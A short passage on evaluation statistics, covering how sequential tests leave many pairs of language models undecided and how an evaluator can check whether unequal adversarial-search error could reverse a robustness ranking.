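Many pairs of models may stay undecided for a long time. Khosravi and Huo applied their method to the twenty highest-scoring language models on each of six benchmarks. After half the questions, it had decided between 0% and 50% of the pairs that truly differed, depending on the benchmark.

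#### Checking for unequal search error

These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of inputs, not from errors in the search. In the example where the search overshoots by 10% on A and 60% on B, a paired interval would strongly support the wrong order.

An evaluator can check a ranking by dividing the larger average distance by the smaller one. If the ratio is 1.16, as for 0.64 and 0.55, the order is wrong whenever the search inflates the first average by over 16% more than the second. To judge whether that is plausible, the evaluator can add a different kind of attack and measure how much each model's distances fall. If they fall by 2% on one model and 20% on the other, the search error is clearly unequal, and a ratio of 1.16 is too small to establish the order.
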